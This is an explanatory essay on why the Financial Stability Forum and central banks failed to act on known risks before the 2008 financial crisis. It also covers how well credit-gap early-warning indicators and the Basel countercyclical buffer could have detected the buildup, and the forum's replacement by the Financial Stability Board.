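Members of the FSF raised most of the problems that later mattered. In September 1999 Nout Wellink, the head of the Dutch central bank, wondered whether banks were becoming too big to run, to supervise or to let fail. In March 2002 Jürgen Stark, of Germany's central bank, asked whether the United States had a housing bubble. About a year later Alastair Clark of the Bank of England asked where the credit risk had gone, and pointed out that the buyers might understand it less well than the banks that had sold it. IMF staff published much the same question in 2004. Before the September 2005 meeting, the secretariat wrote that large banks using similar risk models might all rush to exit their positions at the same time.

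At a meeting in March 2003, Howard Davies, who ran Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), protested that nobody had proper data on how much risk insurance companies were taking over from banks. The Financial Stability Forum (FSF) pressed the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for figures. Members recalled that the answer came slowly and was inadequate. The FSF could ask standard-setting bodies for information but could not compel them to provide it, and these bodies guard their independence.

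The FSF had a macroprudential mandate, and Claudio Borio of the BIS, one of the leading macroprudential economists, helped prepare its agenda. He belonged to a working group of senior staff from central banks, regulators and international bodies that met before each FSF meeting to look for threats.

The discussions still led to very little. Participants remembered them as boring and pointless, with people checking their watches. Members also worried about avian flu, Argentina's default, the invasion of Iraq, stalled trade talks and a fall in the dollar. These were reasonable concerns at the time, but listing them all every six months gave nobody a reason to do anything differently. The public statements hardly changed. In September 2005 members noted that conditions were generally benign but could lead to strains over time, almost the same words they had used after other meetings. They decided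 by consensus and never voted on matters of substance.

American representatives made it harder to sound an alarm. Meyer told Blustein with regret that when Europeans, especially the French, raised the unknown risks of derivatives, he had repeated Greenspan's view that market discipline would take care of them. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's solvency.) John Taylor of the US Treasury suggested to Crockett that the FSF also write about what was going well. Taylor confirms this and says he wanted it to cover both successes and problems. Roger Ferguson, the Fed vice chairman who chaired the FSF from 2003 to 2006, nicknamed the BIS's gloomy chief economist, William White, "Merry Sunshine", though Blustein found no sign that Ferguson favored his own country.

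### Paris and Frankfurt

Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, took over as chairman at a meeting in Paris in September 2006. The secretariat had written beforehand that American house prices were clearly cooling and that many homeowners faced higher mortgage payments, but that the effect on households would probably be gradual. Susan Bies, a Fed governor, said that prices were still rising, but more slowly, and thought there was "some leeway" because many adjustable mortgage rates would not go up for another couple of years. Members generally believed that banks had limited exposure because they had sold mortgage securities to other investors. Wellink thought excessive mortgage lending would harm banks only through their reputations.

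Xavier Musca of the French Treasury and Geithner, by then president of the New York Fed, went further. Musca said that investors were charging too little for risk, that nobody properly understood the links between markets, and that officials ought to rehearse for a crisis. Geithner reported that large institutions had off-balance-sheet risks equal to about half of what was on their balance sheets, and he called for larger buffers and better stress tests. Ian Macfarlane, the outgoing governor of Australia's central bank, closed the Paris meeting by remarking that the FSF had identified many concerns over the years, but that it was not always clear how useful the discussions had been. A year later Callum McCarthy, Davies's successor at the FSA, told the FSF that banks and their supervisors had collectively ignored the off-balance-sheet liabilities whose size Geithner had reported in Paris.

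On March 29, 2007, forty policymakers met in Frankfurt. About two dozen American mortgage lenders had recently closed or gone bankrupt, foreclosures were at a record, and the main question was whether the trouble threatened the global system. Randall Kroszner, a Fed governor, told them that delinquencies had risen sharply on some subprime loans, but that the affected loans, which had variable rates, made up only 7 to 8 percent of American mortgages, and that there was little sign of trouble spreading. The minutes record no objection. A former member told Blustein that nobody said this was unbelievable and that "we basically sat there and formed our own views". He described the pre-crisis meetings as defensive and excessively polite.

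Kroszner's percentage may well have been accurate, but it did not show how much damage the mortgages could do. A small share of mortgages could do great damage if banks with little equity held securities based on them and nobody knew which banks these were. In the worked example of banks selling together, a loss of 2 percent of assets was enough to start the selling. The share of firms that use AI would be a similarly poor guide to what would happen if the AI failed.

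### The worst case gets worse

The secretariat's notes and members' forecasts show how expectations changed:

| FSF meeting | What officials expected | Worst case they described | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, September 2006 | A gradual effect on American households | Trouble at large institutions spreading to others, thought unlikely | Subprime lenders failed in early 2007 |
| Frankfurt, March 2007 | Trouble confined to part of the mortgage market | None mentioned in Blustein's account | Markets seized up in August 2007 |
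| New York, September 2007 | More losses, without danger to core institutions | Severe distress at one core institution | The rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 |
| Rome, March 2008 | Very low American growth, possibly until 2009 | One or more large institutions insolvent, and credit and asset prices falling fast throughout the system | Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 |

Members already knew about the risk of contagion between large institutions, because the secretariat had described it in 2006. But they had no way of deciding how seriously to take it, and took it more seriously only after each new shock.

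The FSF did become more active once the turmoil began. In September 2007 the US Treasury, which had held the FSF back for years, wanted the G7 to have the forum draft a response. Clay Lowery, a Treasury official at the time, told Blustein that this was partly because the problem was no longer just American and partly to deflect European criticism. Draghi formed a small group of central bankers and regulators and kept finance ministries out, fearing they would bicker. In April 2008 the group published 67 recommendations and admitted that the authorities had recognized some of the weaknesses but failed to take effective action.

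In Rome that March, members also discussed more drastic measures, including recapitalizing several big institutions at once and using public money to buy assets that nobody else would. Governments later adopted some of these in some form. The FSF's press release did not mention them, and the public learned about them only because someone leaked a paper to the *Financial Times*. Draghi sent members an indignant email about the leak. Officials had good reason to fear that frank warnings would frighten investors, but secrecy also kept outsiders from testing the optimistic forecasts of previous years.

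The FSF's next regular meeting took place in Amsterdam on September 29, 2008, two weeks after Lehman failed. The secretariat emailed participants two days beforehand that the meeting would be cut short because so many members were busy rescuing banks at home. Kathleen Casey, an American securities regulator, read the email when she landed and flew straight back to Washington. Afterward the FSF issued a one-sentence press release stating only that the meeting had taken place. Blustein regards the meeting as the FSF's greatest fiasco, though the absentees could hardly have put a discussion of vulnerabilities ahead of failing banks.

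Svein Andresen was secretary general of the FSF and then of its successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In the trade publication Risk.net's report *FSB's predecessor 'failed miserably' ahead of crisis*, he harshly criticizes the FSF for not dealing with weaknesses it had known about, such as complicated securitizations and the difficulty of winding up large financial firms. Members had discussed both between 2000 and 2007. His criticism carries weight because he had run the secretariat throughout, but it is also convenient for him, since his main job had been to bring the problems to the members' attention.

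### The BIS and the limits of low inflation

Economists at the BIS disagreed with the prevailing view about how central banks should behave during a boom. Most central banks in rich countries aimed for low and stable inflation, and many had a formal target. They raised interest rates when they expected consumer prices to rise too fast and lowered them when they expected inflation to be too low. By this measure, they succeeded in the years before 2007.

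In *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002), Borio and Philip Lowe, an Australian central banker then at the BIS, argued that dangerous debt could build up while inflation stayed low. When people trust the central bank, firms and workers do not expect prices to rise quickly, so they are slower to raise prices and wages even when demand is strong. The extra spending shows up first in lending and in house and share prices, so a central bank that watches only inflation sees no reason to raise interest rates. Borio and Lowe thought unusually fast growth in both credit and asset prices was a usable warning, and that central banks should sometimes respond by raising rates even if inflation was under control.

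White also argued that cheap imports and productivity gains from technology can hold prices down for good reasons. If a central bank treats this as dangerously weak inflation and cuts rates, it encourages borrowing that the economy does not need. He also objected to the habit of cutting rates sharply after a crash but raising them little during a boom, which over several cycles leaves households and firms with more debt and the central bank with less room to cut. In *Is Price Stability Enough?* (2006) he suggested that central banks look further ahead than the usual two years or so, because the damage from a credit boom can take longer to appear.

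Borio and White presented these views to the central bankers at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2003, two years before Rajan's speech there.

Central bankers had serious reasons for not being persuaded. The economists Ben Bernanke, who became chairman of the Fed in 2006, and Mark Gertler made the standard case that a central bank should respond to asset prices only when these changed the outlook for inflation. Greenspan argued in 2002 that nobody could be sure of a bubble until it burst, and that a small rise in interest rates would not stop one. A rise large enough to stop it might cause the recession that the central bank wanted to avoid. On this view, it was better to wait and cut rates quickly after the bubble burst. The Fed had done that when the technology-share boom ended in 2000, and the recession that followed was mild.

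Supporters of the BIS view replied that a central bank does not have to know the right price of a house to notice that borrowing and house prices are both growing extremely fast. Central banks also act on other things they cannot observe directly, such as the amount of spare capacity in the economy. But Borio, Lowe and White could not say how large an interest rate increase would be enough or how much unemployment it would cause. In 2003 American inflation was very low and the recovery was weak, so following their advice would have done immediate harm, while the benefit would not have been visible. Economists still dispute whether higher interest rates would have done more good than harm.

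The BIS could not compel anyone to follow its advice. Central banks own it, and it was advising them to change a policy that most of them considered their greatest achievement.

### The Bank of England's list

The Bank of England came close to identifying the right weaknesses. In its July 2006 *Financial Stability Report*, staff highlighted the low returns investors were accepting for taking risk, the heavy debts of British households and some companies, and the growing importance of a few large, complex financial firms. They also discussed the global imbalances that preoccupied the IMF. In April 2007 they thought the system had become more vulnerable to a sudden change in conditions, but still judged British finance to be highly resilient. Five months later, depositors queued outside Northern Rock branches to withdraw their money.

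Staff had to judge how likely each weakness was to cause trouble and how much harm it would do. They thought severe trouble was possible but unlikely. British banks were very profitable, and staff thought they had enough capital to absorb the losses, but a boom improves both profits and capital.

The Bank also had few powers to act. The government had moved bank supervision to the FSA in the late 1990s. The Bank kept responsibility for the stability of the system as a whole, but it could not order a bank to hold more capital or limit mortgage lending. It set interest rates to meet an inflation target, and it could lend to banks in an emergency. Otherwise it had to persuade the FSA, the Treasury and the banks themselves. A profitable bank was unlikely to lend less than its competitors because of a report listing many improbable dangers.

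The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell have studied who foresaw the crisis in Britain and why so few did. In *Why Didn't They See It Coming?* (2013), they argue that the warning signs look much plainer in hindsight than they did at the time, and that officials had regarded the risks as acceptable. The Bank's reports fit this account well. The point about hindsight is also a reason for caution in reading the FSF's minutes, since anyone who searches years of discussion for remarks that came true will find some.

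### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

The Fed publishes full transcripts of the meetings of its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), after five years. They are a better record than the FSF's summaries because they show what each person said. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) uses them to examine why the committee was so slow to recognize that the financial system was collapsing.

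*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, an earlier version of the work by the same research team, describes the method. The team combined a close reading of the meeting transcripts from 2000 to 2008 with topic modeling, in which a computer program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. A researcher then has to decide what the groups mean.

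They found that the language of macroeconomics dominated the committee's conversations throughout. Members discussed housing, subprime mortgages and the securities made from them as separate topics, and did not connect them into one account of how foreclosures could damage the wider economy through the banks. According to the earlier paper, members showed surprisingly little awareness of a serious economic meltdown even after Lehman collapsed. The day after the collapse, they left interest rates unchanged.

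Fligstein and colleagues explain this partly by "positive asymmetry", a tendency to interpret uncomfortable facts favorably. Committee members treated anomalies as normal or unimportant. The researchers also blame macroeconomic theory, which gave the committee no ready way to link the mortgage market to the financial instruments built on it. The IMF's main models had much the same gap.

The transcripts are better evidence of what the committee failed to connect than of why it failed to. The FOMC meets to set interest rates, so its members would talk mostly about growth, jobs and inflation even if they were worried about banks. Much of the Fed's bank supervision took place in discussions that the transcripts do not cover. There is also no comparison group. The BIS's dissenters were macroeconomists too, which counts against blaming macroeconomic theory as a whole. The problem was probably a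 particular version of it, in which finance mattered little as long as inflation was stable.

Golub, Kaya and Reay examined a wider range of the Fed's pre-crisis documents, including the same transcripts. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, they concluded that policymakers and staff knew about the relevant developments in finance but seldom paid attention to them. They attribute this to "post hoc interventionism", the belief that the Fed could limit the damage after a disturbance, and to institutional routines that kept the belief in place. Fligstein and colleagues instead stress that the committee could not make sense of the information it had. The two explanations are compatible, since people who expect to limit the damage afterwards have less reason to work out how the developments are connected.

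According to an article on the findings on VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research, the Fed published between 1,000 and 1,500 documents a year, and very few dealt with risks to the whole system. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had alarmed the world's financial authorities, came up in only 12 of 14,253 documents published between 1998 and 2008. The counts cover only published documents, most of which had no reason to mention a hedge fund, but they suggest that the Fed's economists did not treat the episode as a lasting lesson.

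### Which explanation fits the record

A lack of tools explains the Bank of England's inaction better than the Fed's. The Fed supervised the companies that owned America's biggest banks, and in 1994 Congress had given it authority to ban unfair practices by all mortgage lenders. It adopted broad rules under that authority only in July 2008, mainly because its leaders had doubted that the rules were necessary.

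The FSF had a mandate, at least on paper, because Tietmeyer had designed it to consider the whole system, but it lacked the authority to make a powerful member do anything. Blustein (2013), in *Arbiters Amiss*, concludes from this that international financial bodies in general lack the power, and often the will, to stop countries from following policies that endanger others. The case of the offshore centers shows that power and will are linked. The FSF had no legal power over the Bahamas, but its members agreed about the problem and were prepared to threaten to restrict access to their own markets. They would never have threatened the United States in this way, and several of them shared its opinion of financial markets.

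Deference played a part in Frankfurt, where at least one member had doubts and kept quiet, but it cannot be the whole explanation. French and other European officials had been challenging the Americans for years, and the Americans had answered them and carried on. The FOMC was just as complacent, though it had no foreign power to defer to. Its members may, however, have deferred to Greenspan, who had been chairman since 1987 and had an enormous reputation.

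There is less evidence that the rewards of the boom discouraged officials from acting. In Paris, a delegation of bankers, including some from Citigroup and UBS, complained to the FSF about the burden of regulation and asked for a regular dialogue. Almost all members thought the FSF was the wrong place for it, and some worried about setting a precedent. Blustein takes this as a sign that bankers had not captured the FSF, whatever their influence in national capitals. The long American expansion did make people reluctant to criticize American methods. Nobody in the minutes cites the boom's popularity as a reason not to act, but officials would be unlikely to give that reason on the record.

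Shared belief in self-correcting markets is the strongest single explanation for the inaction, because the Fed, which had the most power to act, held that belief most firmly and had few internal doubters. The BIS rejected the belief but could only publish papers, and the French objected to it inside a forum that needed everyone's agreement.

FSF members could have prepared for the failure of a large international bank without believing that a crisis was likely, so their preparations are a further test of whether doubt about a crisis explains their inaction. Countries had different bankruptcy laws and had not agreed on who would take charge or who would pay. Crockett raised the matter in September 2000, and Germany's chief bank regulator, Jochen Sanio, said they needed a script. A confidential 2001 report set out the obstacles and recommended that supervisors keep in regular contact. Four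 years later the secretariat reported some progress, with most arrangements untested.

In November 2006 John Gieve, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed exercises in which the few supervisors most directly involved would work through the collapse of a particular bank. Members and workshop participants thought this was a job for specialists, not the FSF. Gieve tried to start with the Americans, Swiss and Dutch. The British offered to discuss HSBC or Barclays using their real balance sheets, and hoped the Americans would do the same with Citigroup or Lehman Brothers. Gieve told Blustein that there was "no real appetite on the US side" for discussing particular cases.

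Gieve finally got his exercises into the FSF's recommendations of April 2008, which called for the supervisors of each of the largest international firms to hold a first planning meeting by the end of that year. Lehman failed in September, before the deadline. No authority needed a new law or a theory of credit booms to hold such a meeting, and officials had known of the problem for six years and largely agreed about it.

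## Could the buildup have been measured in time?

In March 2002, the same month that Jürgen Stark asked the FSF about an American housing bubble, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe told a BIS conference that officials could recognize a dangerous boom from ordinary statistics while it was happening. Their advice on interest rates, which most central bankers rejected, depended on this claim. *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) tested the claim on 34 industrial and emerging economies, using only the data officials would have had in each year.

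### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

An early-warning indicator needs a statistic, a threshold and a list of past crises. Researchers check each country year by year and record an alarm when the statistic is above the threshold. An alarm counts as correct if a crisis starts within a chosen horizon, say three years, and as false if none does. The hit rate is the share of crises that an alarm preceded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of calm years in which the alarm was on. The lead time is the time between the first alarm and the crisis. It matters because a regulator who needs a year to make banks raise more capital can do little with two months' warning.

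Borio and Lowe had yearly figures from 1960 to 1999, and their countries went through 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. The best single statistic was the credit gap, the number of percentage points by which the ratio of private credit to national income stood above its long-run trend. They preferred a gap to one year's growth because several moderately fast years can leave a country with as much extra debt as one wild year. With a horizon of one year, the choice of threshold made this difference:

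| Alarm when the credit gap exceeds | Crises caught | Calm years with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 79% | about 23% |
| 4 points | 79% | about 18% |
| 5 points | 63% | about 16% |
| 7 points | 55% | about 11% |
| 10 points | 37% | about 7% |

Borio and Lowe report the 18 percent directly. The other figures in the last column are the hit rate multiplied by their "noise-to-signal ratio", which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. A threshold of 4 points is plainly better than 3, but reducing false alarms any further means missing more crises.

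They then required share prices to be at least 40 percent above trend as well. This cut false alarms to less than 5 percent of calm years, but it also lowered the hit rate to 42 percent. The stricter alarm missed several crises in Latin America and Southeast Asia, where soaring share prices were not central. Property prices probably were central there, but few countries had usable figures for them.

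Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed crisis depends on who has to act. Borio and Lowe expected a central bank that raised interest rates on a false alarm to face heavy criticism, so it might want to be almost certain first. Bank supervisors could tighten their standards on weaker evidence. The scores are a little generous, because an alarm that first came in the year of the crisis still counted as a hit, though Borio and Lowe admit that nobody could have acted on an alarm that late.

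Later that year *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) added exchange rates, which matter more in emerging economies that borrow abroad, and two episodes of severe strain, in Britain and the United States in the early 1990s. Much the same thresholds worked best in rich and emerging economies, which is reassuring because hardly any country has had enough crises to set a threshold from its own history. The indicator nearly caught two of the crises it missed. In South Korea the credit and exchange-rate alarms came on a year apart, but the indicator required both at once. In Taiwan the alarm came four years before the crisis, but the longest horizon was three years.

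### From the credit gap to a capital buffer

After 2008, bank supervisors adopted the credit gap as the starting point for a policy, the countercyclical capital buffer, which requires banks to build up extra capital while credit is growing too fast. Banks can use this capital to absorb losses and keep lending when the boom ends. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps.

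National authorities first divide all credit to households and non-financial firms by GDP. They should count bonds, foreign loans and lending by firms other than banks, because a boom financed by others can still hurt banks. A broad measure also gives lenders less reason to shift business into lending that isn't counted. Any official target carries this risk, and Danielsson and Uthemann cite Charles Goodhart's law that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control.

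The second step is to find the trend and subtract it from the ratio. The Committee uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through a series. If R is the credit ratio in quarter t and T the trend, the filter picks the values of T that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (R_t − T_t)² + λ × sum of [(T_{t+1} − T_t) − (T_t − T_{t−1})]²

The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily bending counts. Economists who study ordinary business cycles set it at 1,600 for quarterly data. Because credit cycles last much longer, the Committee sets it at 400,000, which makes the trend very stiff. The filter is also one-sided, meaning the trend for 2005 uses only data up to 2005.

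In the third step, the gap becomes a buffer, which the Committee expresses as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more). The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 points or less and 2.5 percent if it is 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The Committee's figures for Britain show what the rule would have produced before and during the crisis:

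| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| Summer 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Early 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Summer 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Summer 2007 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Early 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The rule would have called for some extra capital three years before depositors queued outside Northern Rock, and for the full buffer one year before. Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, so the full buffer would have been in place only just in time.

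The British figures also show two weaknesses. Between early 1999 and late 2003, credit rose from about 103 to 120 percent of GDP without producing a positive gap, because it had started well below its trend. The trend then climbed by 16 points in less than four years, as the filter counted the boom as part of the trend. The second weakness is that the gap was largest in 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking, at a time when regulators would have wanted banks to use the buffer. The Committee tells authorities to look at market prices and banks' losses when deciding whether to release the buffer. It does not want them to follow the rule mechanically at any stage, and they may set a different buffer if they explain why.

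The Committee chose the credit gap after comparing it with other statistics, relying on a 2010 study by Mathias Drehmann and four co-authors. Bank profits had risen strongly before the crisis in Britain and the United States but were a poor guide in most other cases. Low loan losses could not reveal an excessive boom, since losses are low in every good year. Interest-rate spreads, which show how much extra risky borrowers pay, were a good guide before 2007 but would have made the mild trouble around 2001 look worse than the strains of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

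The gap had also been large before many crises, though the 2007–08 cases were mixed. The Committee gives these average gaps, in points:

| Country and start of crisis | Fifth year before | Third year before | Last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Britain, 2007 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Ireland, 2008 | 12.6 | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −14.0 | −4.8 | 1.2 |
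| Germany, 2007 | −0.4 | −7.4 | −11.2 |

German and Swiss banks lost money on assets abroad while credit at home was growing slowly. No version of the domestic credit gap could have shown this.

The Committee picked the limits of 2 and 10 points to fit this history, so these results are not an independent test. It wanted the lower limit to be reached two or three years before a crisis, and the upper limit to be reached before the worst crises.

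### Why most alarms are false

When crises are rare, even a good indicator can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that crises start in 4 percent of country-years, and that an indicator catches 70 percent of them but also gives a false alarm in 15 percent of calm years. Among 1,000 country-years, it would catch 28 of the 40 crises and give false alarms in 144 of the 960 calm years. Only 28 of its 172 alarms, about 16 percent, would be correct.

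A crisis is still unlikely after this alarm, but the risk is 16 percent, compared with 4 percent in an average year and about 1.4 percent in a year without an alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15 to 5 percent would raise the share of alarms that are true to 37 percent, whereas catching every crisis would raise it to only 22 percent. With Danielsson and Uthemann's figure of one crisis year in 43, only 10 percent of the original indicator's alarms would be true.

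For industrial countries, Borio and Lowe's preferred combination of credit and share prices caught 63 percent of crises within three years and misclassified only one observation in 28, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. When they required credit, share prices and the exchange rate all to be high at once, fewer than 40 percent of alarms were false, but the indicator caught only a third of the crises.

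Specialists, too, can mistake an indicator's noise-to-signal ratio for the share of its alarms that are false. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) reported ratios of 6 to 14 percent for several indicators and took this to mean that between one and three alarms in every 20 were wrong. The indicator with the 14 percent ratio caught ten of 13 crises and gave false alarms in 11 percent of calm years. The sample contained roughly 350 calm country-years, which implies nearly 40 false alarms. The ten crises could have produced at most 30 correct alarms, three per crisis. By this rough count, more than half the alarms were false.

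A false alarm wastes less if the precaution is cheap. With 16 percent of alarms true, a precaution that prevented all the damage would pay for itself if a crisis cost more than about six times as much. This favors modest capital buffers over steep interest rate increases, and is consistent with Borio and Lowe's view that supervisors can act on weaker evidence. Danielsson and Uthemann are more doubtful about broad monitoring, arguing that anyone scanning a system this complex would receive a very large number of warnings, most of them false, and that acting on them might discourage risk-taking that society wants.

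Some alarms also count as false for poor reasons. The credit gap would have signalled the need for a buffer in Germany in the late 1990s. German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards, but the alarm counts as false because the strain fell short of a full crisis. An alarm also counts as false if it leads officials to prevent a crisis.

### The test of 2004 to 2008

Borio and Lowe warned in 2002 that they had not tested their indicators on crises outside their sample. Borio and Drehmann ran that test after the crash. They set the thresholds using data from 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, then applied them to the years 2004 to 2008.

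The original indicator, which combined credit with share prices, gave no warning, even for the United States. In earlier cycles, share prices had usually peaked about two years before property prices, so they could serve as a proxy for property prices. This time share prices peaked in the early 2000s and property prices peaked only around 2006 or later, after the indicator had switched off.

Adding property prices improved the result. With the lowest thresholds, the alarm caught four of the seven countries where more than one large bank had failed or needed government capital, and half of the 14 countries in distress under a looser definition. But it gave false alarms in about a third of calm years. With the highest thresholds, it caught only the United States, and only if the researchers used a house-price index for ten large cities. On that index, American house prices crossed the highest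 threshold as early as 2004. On the federal housing regulator's national index, they were never more than about 16 percent above trend, barely past the lowest threshold of 15. An American official in 2005 could have cited a reputable index for or against raising the alarm.

The misses included Germany and the Netherlands, where the banks' losses came from abroad. Borio and Drehmann suggested calculating the indicator for every country a banking system had lent to and weighting the results by the amount lent. They could only sketch this, because property prices were missing for most countries outside their sample and the figures on banks' foreign lending went back only to 1999.

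Property prices were added just after a property crash, so hindsight helped, but both of the 2002 papers had already named them as the series most worth adding. The credit gap alone had also been high in the United States since at least 2001. It was a usable warning that debt was growing unusually fast, though it could not have shown that the crisis would come in 2007.

The IMF's retrospective exercise of 2009 flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland using data from 2006. Hindsight is much more likely to have shaped this result, because staff built the method after learning which weaknesses had mattered, and such a method will usually pick out the cases that inspired it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledged the problem but did not report how many other countries the exercise would have flagged. Three correct alarms out of three would be much more impressive than three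 out of 15. A fair test would leave the method unchanged and score it on later crises.

### The argument over predictability

Researchers can get around the shortage of crises by studying a longer period. Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, assembled yearly figures for bank lending, money, output and prices in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. They found that credit growth in the preceding years was a highly significant predictor of financial crises, and that adding other variables improved the predictions very little. They also found some evidence that the danger increases with the size of the financial sector.

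The long series also shows why the money supply was no longer an adequate measure of credit. Before the Second World War, bank loans grew by about 4.2 percent a year on average and broad money (cash and most bank deposits) by 3.7 percent. After the war, loans grew by 10.9 percent and money by 8.6 percent. Banks were funding more and more of their lending with borrowed funds that were not deposits, so the money supply did not include a growing part of the debt.

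A statistically significant predictor can still give many false alarms. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen, 2022) reports how often crises followed credit booms, which is easier for an official to use. In a sample of 42 countries since 1950, when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years, in either the business or the household sector, a financial crisis began within the next three years about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. The paper concludes that crises are substantially predictable and that authorities should restrain credit booms. A 40 percent chance is high enough to justify expensive precautions, even though most of these booms did not end in a crisis within three years.

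The economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel drew a much gloomier conclusion from the crisis itself. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009), they compared 107 countries, measuring the damage to each by changes in its output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate during 2008. They looked for explanations among more than 60 national characteristics from 2006 or earlier, including asset prices, financial regulation and external deficits. Few of the commonly cited causes explained which countries suffered most. They argued that if the causes could not be found even afterwards, there was reason to doubt early-warning systems, which must also get the timing right. A companion paper added countries' trade and financial links with the United States, which did not explain the pattern either.

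This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Rose and Spiegel compared countries with one another in a single global crisis, when a country could lose output or see its currency fall without having had a credit boom. The studies of credit booms mostly examine when a given country is in more danger than usual. Rose and Spiegel's result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that anyone can predict which countries the next crisis will hit, but weaker evidence against the claim that a country where debt and house prices are rising fast is taking a large risk.

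Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011) made a narrower criticism in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*. They recalculated the American gap with data that became available later and found revisions as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mostly from changes in the estimated trend, and only a little from corrections to the credit and GDP statistics. The trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, which is where officials need it. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated that a regulator who relied on the gap might wrongly curb a large volume of lending, although loan interest rates would rise only modestly.

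Supporters of the credit-to-GDP gap can reply that the historical tests used the one-sided trend, errors included, and the gap was still high before many crises. It can be a useful alarm even if it is a bad estimate of how much lending is excessive. But the Basel rule uses the size of the gap to set the size of the capital buffer, so the criticism still applies to that use.

Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis answered the critics in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014). They conceded that many objections had merit, but thought some critics had misunderstood the buffer's purpose and the indicator's intended role. They maintained that the gap was a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Giese and colleagues also acknowledge its past success, but point out that this does not guarantee it will signal the next crisis, and recommend using it with other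 indicators.

Researchers have since questioned the filter as well as the statistic. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, tested different values of λ on data from 15 countries over almost 150 years. A value much lower than the Basel one, which makes the trend follow the data more closely, predicted crises best. The 2008 crisis did not drive this result.

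Another addition is the debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. Aldasoro (2018) and colleagues at the BIS note that it can be a better indicator than the credit gap when debt builds up slowly over many years and leaves borrowers exposed to a rise in interest rates. It too was comparatively high before past crises, and the indicators worked better together. Most countries do not collect figures on repayments, so economists estimate them from the stock of debt, its maturity and interest rates.

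### What the measurement depended on

All these tests depended on decades of records that nobody had kept for early warning. Credit and national income are both sums of money, so their ratio means roughly the same thing in Norway as in Mexico, and researchers can apply one threshold to both countries. Even so, building comparable series took a great deal of work. Schularick and Taylor combined official statistics with the work of individual economic historians, and some of their early figures for the Netherlands and Spain cover only commercial banks. Because of such differences, they mostly compared each country with its own past.

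Indicators were less reliable where the data series they needed did not exist. The BIS began collecting property prices systematically in 1990 and found it very hard to get comparable figures. Twelve years later, Borio and Lowe still had hardly any reliable long series for emerging economies, so they used share prices instead, and their indicator gave no warning of the largest financial crisis since the 1930s.

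The researchers also needed many past crises to learn from. Borio and Lowe had 38 in their first paper and 40 in their second, which was possible only by pooling data across countries. Borio and Drehmann used 13 crises to set their thresholds, so catching one more raised the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points. They advised policymakers to look at broad ranges instead of exact thresholds.

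## What changed after 2008, and has it caught later buildups?

Governments acted before economists agreed on which indicators worked. In 2009 and 2010 they turned the FSF into a larger body with firmer rules, widened the IMF's surveillance of rich countries, and began creating committees to watch the whole financial system. The rush for cash in March 2020 and the collapse in the price of British government bonds in September 2022 tested these arrangements, but neither grew out of the kind of lending boom that the credit gap can detect.

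### From Forum to Board

By late 2008 the emerging economies would no longer accept a forum of rich countries. Mario Draghi, the FSF's chairman, asked to speak when finance ministers and central bank governors from the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes the large emerging economies, met in São Paulo that November. According to Blustein, the Brazilian hosts told Draghi he could speak as governor of the Bank of Italy, but not as chairman of a body that excluded them.

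At their April 2009 London summit, G20 leaders replaced the FSF with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which included every G20 member. Brazil, Russia, India and China got three seats each, the same number as each G7 country. Attendance at full meetings rose from about 42 people to more than 70, so Draghi created a smaller steering committee to keep work moving. The FSB now has 71 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*.

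The FSB has a charter but no treaty, and its decisions are not binding. In 2012 it had about two dozen staff, roughly three times as many as the FSF. According to Pagliari (2013), in *Governing Financial Stability*, countries that join promise to adopt international financial standards, to publish the IMF's and World Bank's findings on how well they comply, and to undergo an FSAP review. By January 2010 every member, including the United States, had taken part in an FSAP or started one.

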